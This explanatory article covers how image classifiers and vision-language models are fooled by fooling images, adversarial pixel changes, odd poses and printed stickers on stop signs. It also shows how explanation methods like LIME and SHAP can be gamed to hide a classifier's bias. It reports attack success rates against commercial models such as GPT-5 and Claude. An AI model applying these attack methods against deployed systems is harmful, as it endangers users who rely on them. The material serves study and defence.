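# Spoofing deep neural networks, and the boundary cases where their explanations fail

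## How an image classifier decides, and what an explanation of it claims

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Such networks sort photographs, help read medical scans and pick out road signs for vehicles. Spoofing a network means using only its input to make it give a wrong answer. A crafted image file can do this, and so can a printed sign or an ordinary object in an unusual pose.

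Engineers also use "spoofing" for faking a sensor's signal, which makes the measurement itself false. For instance, someone can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position. When someone spoofs a network, the camera still records what is really in front of it, and the error arises when the network classifies the picture.

### From pixels to a percentage

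An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixels, usually with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs one score for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "speed limit" and "yield". Developers collect labelled images and run a training procedure rather than writing the rule from pixels to scores by hand. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the function's numerical weights so that the score of the correct label rises relative to the others. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the classifier scores new images with the same arithmetic.

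Raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Most classifiers turn them into shares with the softmax formula, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give powers of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the shares are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence.

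The shares add up to 100% whatever the image contains. Given a photograph of a teapot, the road-sign classifier still divides the total among stop sign, speed limit and yield, because the formula has no place for "none of these" unless the developers included such a class. The shares also depend only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the top class the same 66.5% as before, though all three are low, while scores of 20, 10 and 0 give it 99.995%. Confidence therefore measures how far one class's score exceeds those of the other listed classes, and it need not match how often the classifier is right. This makes fooling images possible, which mean nothing to a person but which a network assigns to a class with high confidence.

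### Three meanings of "boundary case"

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more per class. The decision boundary is where the answer changes from one class to another. The two highest scores tie there, so neither can exceed 50%.

An image classified with 99% confidence can still lie close to a boundary, because if the scores change steeply, a very small change to the pixels can close a wide gap between them. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the network's answer changes while a person's would not.

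People use "boundary case" (or "edge case") for at least three different things, which a stop sign can illustrate. If mud covers part of the sign and the scores for "stop sign" and "speed limit" come out almost equal, the image is near a decision boundary. If the sign is clean but hangs upside down, and the training images included hardly any inverted stop signs, the image is at the edge of the training data. If the sign is clean and upright but a vehicle designed for clear weather approaches it in thickening fog, the situation is at the edge of the operating conditions. The industry calls these conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is meant to work.

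An image can be a boundary case in one of these senses but not the others. The classifier may give the inverted sign a 98% score for "yield", so a rule that flags low confidence would miss it. It may also label the sign in the fog correctly and with high confidence, because its training set happened to include foggy pictures, even though the vehicle would be outside the conditions its maker intended.

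### Attribution maps

An explanation of a classifier can be local, about one answer to one image, or global, about its behaviour as a whole. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, emphasises this difference. It also describes explanation as exploration, where people come to understand a system by working with it, for example by looking for its bugs. One proposal is to use spoofing in a similar way. Most of the common methods, however, are local and give the user a finished explanation.

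The most familiar kind of explanation is an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the answer and usually appears as a heatmap over the image. The simplest version uses gradients, calculated backwards through the network, to measure for each pixel how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The map therefore shows only which pixels the score is most sensitive to at this exact image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can matter a great deal and still get a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off. Gradient maps are also poor at telling classes apart. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and for "dog" can look nearly identical.

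Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* to fix that last fault. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of small grids, called feature maps, that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. The last of these layers responds to large patterns, such as parts of objects, and preserves their locations. Grad-CAM takes the score of one class, before the softmax, and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer. It averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative totals to zero.

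For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the map is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, stretched to cover the whole image. It can locate the cat but cannot show whether the stripes led to the label "tiger cat", so they multiply it with a finer gradient-based map. The averaging can also make the map misrepresent what the prediction depended on. A later variant, HiResCAM, corrects this by leaving out the averaging.

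Other methods run the network on altered copies of the input and observe the output, without needing access to its internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which cuts the image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present, with copies closer to the original counting for more in the fit. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. The claim is that the network behaves roughly like the weighted sum near this image. Sometimes no such sum exists. The paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where greying out patches will never reveal that the tint was the reason.

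*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features (patches, for an image) and the payoff is the network's output. When the features are added one at a time in a random order, the output changes as each is added. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders. Twenty features already give about a million combinations to evaluate, so in practice programs use a sample. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only this division has a certain set of desirable properties, one of which is that the contributions add up to the actual output.

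The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. An absent feature has to be replaced with something, such as grey, black, a blur, or pixels from another picture. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice matters with a model that multiplies two numbers, both of them 1. If "absent" means 0 for both numbers, each gets half the credit. If the comparison starts from 1 for the first number and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. Both results are correct for their own starting point, but a user looking at a heatmap rarely knows which starting point was used. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

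Greyed-out copies resemble hardly anything in the training set, so LIME and SHAP base their explanation of an ordinary image partly on boundary cases that fall outside the training data. A developer can exploit this to hide a classifier's bias. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how Slack and colleagues built a wrapper around a biased classifier. The wrapper left the classifier's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged but gave different answers to the altered copies, so the explanations hid the bias.

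### Counterfactuals and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it if the income had been £45,000. In their definition, everything else stays constant, and the change is ideally as small as possible. Counterfactual explanations are therefore a natural reply to contrastive questions of the form "why this answer and not that one?"

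A counterfactual explanation describes only how a system's output depends on facts outside the system, not how the system works inside. Anyone who can run the system can therefore check the explanation by making the change it describes and looking at the output. But many different changes may reverse the same decision, and the smallest may be one the applicant cannot make, so Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer several. Images pose an additional problem. The smallest pixel change that moves a stop sign across the decision boundary may be invisible to a person, in which case the counterfactual is also an adversarial example. It correctly shows where the boundary lies but gives a driver no reason she could use.

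Written explanations most resemble the reasons people give each other, such as "this is a stop sign because it is red and has eight sides". Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can produce them on request. An older design attaches a separate text generator to a classifier and trains it on human-written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that nothing in that design guarantees any link between the generated explanation and how the classifier reached its answer. Their paper is about natural language processing (NLP), but the point also applies to images. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of written explanations in tasks that combine images and language, distinguishes a sound argument for the answer from an account of how the model decided. Being red and eight-sided is a good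 reason to call something a stop sign, even if the network relied on the pole and the junction behind the sign.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

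People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps its users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a wrong answer, yet every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

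Evaluators use indirect tests instead. In one, called erasure, they blank out the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the map was probably wrong about what mattered, although for images the blanked copy is again unlike anything in the training data. Each test rests on assumptions of this sort, and different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of language models, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

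Jacovi and Goldberg think it is a waste of effort to keep proving that explanation methods are not strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will inevitably differ from what the model does on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks or groups of similar inputs. That seems right, and it makes the boundary cases important, because a method that is faithful enough on clean, upright stop signs may not be on muddy or inverted ones, where a user needs it most.

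### Appropriate trust and the limits of knowledge

Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier identifies 90 out of 100 signs correctly. A driver who accepts every answer trusts it too much on ten signs, while one who ignores it loses 90 correct answers, so the driver needs a way to tell which answers are right. This is a matter of trusting a single prediction enough to act on it, which Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish from trusting a model enough to put it into use.

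Explanations can help people decide whether to trust a model. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The high accuracy came from a quirk of the dataset, so the explanation was a reason to trust the classifier less.

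The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four principles for systems intended to be explainable. *Explanation* requires the system to supply evidence or reasons for its output, whatever their quality. *Meaningful* requires that the intended audience can understand them. *Explanation accuracy*, the report's version of faithfulness, requires that they correctly reflect how the system produced the output. This is separate from decision accuracy, because a system can correctly describe how it reached a wrong answer. People do badly on explanation accuracy too, and the report cites experiments in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made.

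*Knowledge limits* is the principle that bears most directly on spoofing. A system should operate only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird species classifier, which should report that it finds no bird in a photograph of an apple, and that a blurred photograph of a bird is too poor to identify the species.

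A threshold on softmax confidence may reject the blurred bird if the blur leaves several species nearly tied, but it may not reject the apple. The apple's shares still add up to 100% across the species on the list, and if the robin's share happens to be well ahead, the apple passes the threshold and the classifier labels it a robin. Detecting the apple requires a separate check on whether the input belongs to the classifier's domain. According to the report, only limited work on evaluating knowledge limits was known when it appeared, and its survey of evaluation methods leaves that principle out.

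## Confident wrong classifications and why they arise

A bird classifier that labels an apple a robin makes an accidental error, but researchers can also produce such errors deliberately. They can generate an image that shows no recognizable object but that a network labels with near certainty. They can also alter a good photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, or show the network an everyday object from a rarely photographed angle. These errors have partly different causes, and a defence against one may not prevent the others, although people often group them together.

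### Pictures of nothing

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that two standard networks of the time would label confidently. The algorithm improves a population of candidate images through random changes and selection. The first network, AlexNet, was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. The second, LeNet, was trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST and misclassified 0.94% of test digits.

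The algorithm stored the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. At each step it picked one of these pictures at random, changed it at random and ran the result through the network. The new picture replaced the stored one in every class where it scored higher. The search needed only the network's outputs, and it did not take into account whether a picture looked like, say, a starfish to a person.

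The outcome depended on how the program stored a picture. In the direct encoding, each pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise and changed independently, so the results looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Evolution built the formula from functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine applied to the vertical coordinate makes it repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would find some too.

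On MNIST, the direct encoding produced static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, in fewer than 50 generations. The indirect encoding reached the same confidence in a few generations, with patterns of strokes that nobody would read as digits. Fooling AlexNet on ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of the direct encoding, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, compared with AlexNet's median of 86.7% on ordinary photographs that it classified correctly.

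The indirectly encoded pictures contain some recognizable features of their assigned classes. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search only had to find features that distinguished a class from the other 999, without assembling them into an object. Many pictures repeat one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects, since a network that had learned that structure should be less confident when a picture contains repetition rarely seen in real photographs, such as many rows of remote-control buttons.

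Cats and dogs were harder to fake than other classes. ImageNet contains many breeds, so the network saw more cats and dogs in training and may have learned them better. Softmax may also contribute, because its probabilities must add up to 100%. A pattern that raises the score for one kind of spaniel tends to raise the scores for similar spaniels too, which splits the probability among them.

Some pictures also fooled networks that the search had not used. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second copy of each network from a different random start. On ImageNet, the second copy gave 64.4% of the pictures the same label as the first, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about a fifth of the pictures. When the search used the average confidence of three networks,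 it still found pictures at 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

An obvious remedy is to train the network on the images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for fooling images, retrained the network, and ran the evolutionary search again on the result. On MNIST they repeated this until they had a fifteenth network, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in the newly evolved images fluctuated, falling as low as 72.52%, but it was 99.15% for the last network. On ImageNet a single round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class had to be about seven times the size of an ordinary one, since a class of normal size gave no protection.

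Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the indirect encoding's patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. In a further test that supports this, they gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 pictures from Picbreeder, all of which people could recognise, and it put 45 of them in the new class. The network had therefore learned the style that the formulas produce, rather than that a picture contains no object. A search with another encoding might well have fooled it.

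The study shows that fooling images exist for most classes and that a simple search can find them, but it does not estimate how often a camera would record one by chance. *SPOOF* (2025) used an even simpler search, little more than a greedy procedure that keeps a pixel change if it raises the classifier's confidence. Several classifiers gave high-confidence labels to the resulting images, which were almost blank.

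### Altered photographs and overturned buses

The first of these errors to attract attention came from slightly altered photographs. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a photograph's pixels that would make a network mislabel it. The changes they found were invisible, and many also misled networks trained on different images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a much faster method that takes a single step computed from the network's gradient. In their best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

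These adversarial examples show that the decision boundary is very close to ordinary photographs, in directions that people do not perceive. They are little evidence about errors that arise naturally, because random noise of the same size rarely changes the classification.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as buses and motor scooters, in different positions, rather than making subtle changes to an image's pixels. The classifier Inception-v3 recognised these objects in their usual poses but misclassified about 97% of the poses tried. It labelled a school bus seen from an odd angle a punching bag, with near-total confidence. Nearly all of the poses that misled Inception-v3 also misled two other ImageNet classifiers.

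A bus can overturn without an attacker, so this result bears more directly on safety than the other two. But the 97% is not a failure rate for real traffic, because it gives every orientation equal weight and buses are usually upright.

The three cases are boundary cases in different senses. The altered panda lies near a decision boundary, and the overturned bus is at the edge of the training data. A fooling image may be far from both the training data and every decision boundary, so a search for near-ties between classes would not find it.

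### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with an argument that applies even to a simple linear classifier. Suppose a program chooses between two classes by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the products to get a score *s*. Softmax then gives the first class a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so a score of 0 gives 50%.

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The image starts with a score of −2, which gives 12% confidence in the first class. Shifting every pixel by 0.05, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score per pixel, or 5 across all 10,000. The score rises to 3 and the confidence to 95%, though each pixel has moved by only 5% of its range.

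Random noise has a much weaker effect because most of the pixels' contributions cancel. If each pixel moves by 0.05 in a random direction, the total is typically around 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the crafted change, and the confidence stays close to 12%.

Deep networks consist largely of weighted sums joined by very simple functions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes them close enough to linear for the effect seen in a single weighted sum to carry over. One step along the gradient is often enough to change the network's answer, which supports their argument, because in a strongly curved function the gradient would be a poor guide after a very short distance.

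This argument is incomplete. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the ordinary score is also a sum over all the pixels, so more pixels can amplify the evidence for the correct class as well as the attack. Having many dimensions makes a classifier fragile only if it also puts a good deal of weight on directions in which real images hardly differ, and the argument does not explain why training should lead to that.

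### Why confidence rises far from the training data

A sum of small changes can carry a photograph across a nearby boundary, but that does not explain why static would score 99.99%. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that training only requires a classifier to separate the classes. The boundary between "starfish" and "baseball" must pass between the photographs of each, but it also continues through the rest of image space, where there are no photographs. The region on the starfish side can be much larger than the part starfish photographs occupy. A picture deep inside that region is far from any boundary, so it may get high confidence even though it resembles nothing in the training set.

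The functions inside most image classifiers make this worse. The most common, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. A weighted sum scales the same way if it has no bias term (a constant added regardless of the input). In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel value by ten therefore multiplies every score by ten.

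Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, and these also grow tenfold. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.5, the leading class gets 62% confidence. Multiplying the input by ten widens the gap to 5 and raises the confidence to 99.3%, even though the picture contains the same pattern and provides no more evidence for the answer.

Real networks have bias terms, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that these do not prevent extreme confidence on inputs that are scaled up far enough. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because there are finitely many regions, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region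 that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at its own steady rate while the constants stay the same, so the class whose score grows fastest pulls ahead without limit and its confidence approaches 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same linear function within a region, and training would hardly ever produce two that do.

Pixel values in an image have a fixed range, and the theorem does not prove that a fooling image exists within it. The theorem does rule out the idea that such a network becomes less certain as inputs grow stranger. Because it holds for almost any weights, more training of the same kind cannot remove the effect. Hein and colleagues also trained a network to spread its probability evenly across the classes when shown noise images. This lowered its confidence on noise and similar inputs, but the theorem still applies to inputs further from the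 training data.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested a different solution, in which a generative model estimates how probable an image is, so that a system could lower its confidence in a label when the image is improbable. In 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet. Once they had improved, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. A low probability is therefore not a reliable sign that an image is unlike the training data.

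### Patterns that predict the label and that people do not see

The linear argument did not explain why a network would give weight to faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that correlate with the correct label, both in the training set and in new images. Training rewards the use of anything that predicts the label, so the network learns to use these patterns. An adversarial example replaces them with the patterns of another class and leaves the features people notice in place.

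"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, the researchers picked a class at random, altered the picture slightly until a trained network gave that class as its answer, and changed the label to match. A dog might now carry the label "cat", and to a person nearly the whole training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%.

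The new network could hardly have learned to recognise cats from pictures of dogs, ships and lorries, so it must have learned largely from the invisible alterations. What it learned also worked on real cats. In a stricter version of the experiment, each class always took the label of the next one, so anything visible in a picture consistently indicated a wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. This account also explains why one adversarial example misleads many networks. If the patterns are in the photographs, networks trained separately will find many of the same ones.

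Later work has narrowed the claim. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful. At least some of the errors are therefore quirks of one network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the fragile patterns were of little use in other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, although the patterns that survive small alterations remained useful. The fragile patterns therefore seem to be real, but useful mainly for labeling one collection of pictures.

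The training photographs show buses on their wheels, and nothing in the training procedure makes a network treat a bus as the same object when it is turned over. This is enough to explain why networks misclassify the overturned bus, so none of the above is needed.

### Scores under attack

If fragile patterns cause the trouble, developers can try to make them useless during training. Adversarial training alters each training picture to fool the network, then adjusts the weights until the network labels the altered copy correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the results. Its main test lets an attacker change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3%. A standard set of attacks called AutoAttack then searches within that limit for a change that produces a wrong answer.

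In April 2026, the best network on the list classified 93.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. An ordinary network without adversarial training scored 94.78% and 0%. The first widely used adversarially trained network, from a 2018 paper, scores 44.04% under attack. Accuracy under attack has improved since then, but the leading network dates from 2024 and needed 300 million additional synthetic images. Even on that network, the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one for about one picture in five.

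The task is harder with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best score under attack listed by RobustBench is 42.66%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% on ImageNet, then a record, using a network with a billion parameters and a billion training images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that nearly all classifiers built without adversarial training score below 10% under AutoAttack. It also cites a criticism of the benchmark, which is that AutoAttack's changes can be large enough for other software to detect easily.

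These scores are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. The second-ranked network on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its unusual design lowered its score to 73.10%. Another defence's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The scores also cover only one kind of alteration, so a network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail on fooling images or odd poses.

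Making a network robust usually also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, and papers tend to leave this out. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. On unaltered pictures, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (under the 8-step limit), 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points or less. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Such a loss would be expected under Ilyas and colleagues' account, since a network that stops using fragile but predictive patterns loses some accuracy.

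The patterns that remain are not necessarily the ones people use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The classifiers matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

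The figures near 50% look worse than they are because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers. Exactly one of them agrees with each participant, so the average over all four has to be 50%. The even split shows that none of the four was closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with participants on 67.3% of judgements on average, while participants agreed with one another on 81.3%. The gap is clear, but the pictures were chosen to be contentious.

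### Current vision-language models

An attacker can try to control a vision-language model's whole description of an image rather than a single label. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 photographs so that commercial models would describe a different picture chosen in advance. They computed the alterations with open models, without querying the commercial ones. They report that the attack succeeded for 93% of the pictures on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they also queried the model under attack about 120 times per picture, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

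These percentages count an alteration as successful if an automatic comparison gave the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture a similarity score of at least 0.3, on a scale up to 1. The descriptions matched at least one of three keywords for the chosen picture in 73% to 91% of cases, but all three in only 10% to 22%. So the alterations usually moved the description closer to that of the chosen picture but seldom reproduced it in full. The alterations were also fairly large, at up to 16 steps out of 255, twice what RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10, and the attack was weaker with smaller ones.

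Models that reason at length before answering were also vulnerable. The attack succeeded on 81% of pictures with OpenAI's o3 and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended thinking mode.

Resistance varies widely between models and is hard to separate from the strength of the attack. The best earlier method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 20% of the time, which could easily have been mistaken for robustness. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both a picture and its caption and asked models whether the two matched. One attack misled the small GPT-4.1 versions about 69% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47% and GPT-5 nano 33%. In tests on small open models, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) could make Phi-3.5-Vision give a chosen wrong answer only about 2% of the time, however large an alteration it allowed, compared with at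 least 26% for FastVLM. Why Phi-3.5-Vision resisted so well is an open question.

Some alterations are plainly visible. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) found that adding text and graphics unrelated to a picture's subject raised the models' confidence in wrong classes. Warning the models about such additions in the prompt helped only partly, and least against graphics without text. Altered signs and objects in the physical world exploit similar weaknesses.

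Odd poses have become less of a problem for some models. *A Comparison between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (Ollikka et al., 2024) found that people did better than leading image classifiers and vision-language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, though Gemini 1.5 coped well. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy dropped to about the level of the networks, which suggests that people need extra processing time to recognise an overturned object.

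### Calibration and the option of not answering

A network that makes mistakes would be safer if its confidence were low when it was likely to be wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that deep networks of the time were typically overconfident and that a very simple correction called temperature scaling worked well. It divides all the scores by one number before the softmax, and developers choose the number that best fits labelled pictures held back from training. For example, dividing scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in the top class from 66.5% to 50.6%.

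The correction never changes which class comes first, so it doesn't fix wrong answers. It makes the confidence right on average for pictures like those developers used to fit it. A picture with scores of 20, 10 and 0 still gets 99.3% confidence after the same division. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration on ordinary test pictures does not guarantee calibration on blurred, noisy or otherwise shifted ones, and that confidence became less reliable as the shift grew.

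Rejecting classifications below a confidence threshold works reasonably well for ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues measured a median confidence of 86.7% when AlexNet was right and 33.7% when it was wrong, so a threshold of 50% would reject more than half of the wrong answers and keep more than half of the correct ones. The fooling images had a median confidence of 88.11%, so a threshold high enough to reject half of them would also reject more than half of the correctly classified photographs.

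An explicit "none of these" class avoids that trade-off, but only for the kinds of picture that developers think to include. The retrained ImageNet network is an example, although it learned to reject a style. A separate detector for suspicious inputs has the same weakness, and an attacker can target the detector too. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten of the proposed detectors they examined by searching for alterations that misled both the classifier and the detector. Such checks are much more useful against mud, blur and apples, which do not adapt to evade them.

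A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, so it can answer that it cannot tell, but it does not always do so when it should. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested models on progressively degraded photographs and asked for a confidence with each answer. Shown a picture of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude named the exact bridge with 90% confidence. As the blur increased, it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", and finally Lake Como in Italy with 75% confidence. GPT-4V, shown a photograph of a sheep under increasing noise, answered with 90% confidence that the animal was wearing a blue blanket. Only at the heaviest noise did it report that the picture seemed degraded and lower its confidence to 30%.

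## Spoofing vehicles, robots and cameras in the physical world

An attacker has far less control over a road sign than over an image file, where they can set the exact value of every pixel. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, sun and shade change the printed colours, and the sign appears at a new size and angle in every frame as the camera approaches. The camera may not pick up alterations as faint as those in the panda photograph, and the attacker cannot change the trees and buildings behind the sign. A vehicle also takes many pictures of the same sign and may compare them with readings from other sensors, so a mistake about one picture may not matter.

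### The altered stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for patterns that would survive these conditions. They searched for a single pattern that worked on average over many photographs of a sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They kept the changes on the sign's surface and favoured colours that a printer can reproduce. The best-known result was a few black and white stickers that a passer-by might take for graffiti.

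They put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). Their classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The classifier gave the false label to 84.8% of those frames, but had recognised the same sign without stickers in every frame. New stickers made a second classifier give the false label in 80% of the still photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

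The classifier was much less certain than the networks that labelled fooling images. Its confidence in "speed limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79% across the 15 photographs, and in one of them "stop" was close behind at 31%. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers, had full access to the weights, and cut the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped the pictures roughly at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the first classifier gave the intended false label only 70% of the time and the second only 60%. They still gave a wrong label of some kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

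A vehicle's camera images aren't already cropped to the sign, so the vehicle needs an object detector, a network that searches a whole scene and marks where each object is. Later in 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reached the conclusion in its title using data that Eykholt's team had shared. Eykholt's team then adapted its method to a widely used detector called YOLO. The dispute continued into 2019, when *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field, said altered signs still posed no danger to detectors, while *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* described altered signs that consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

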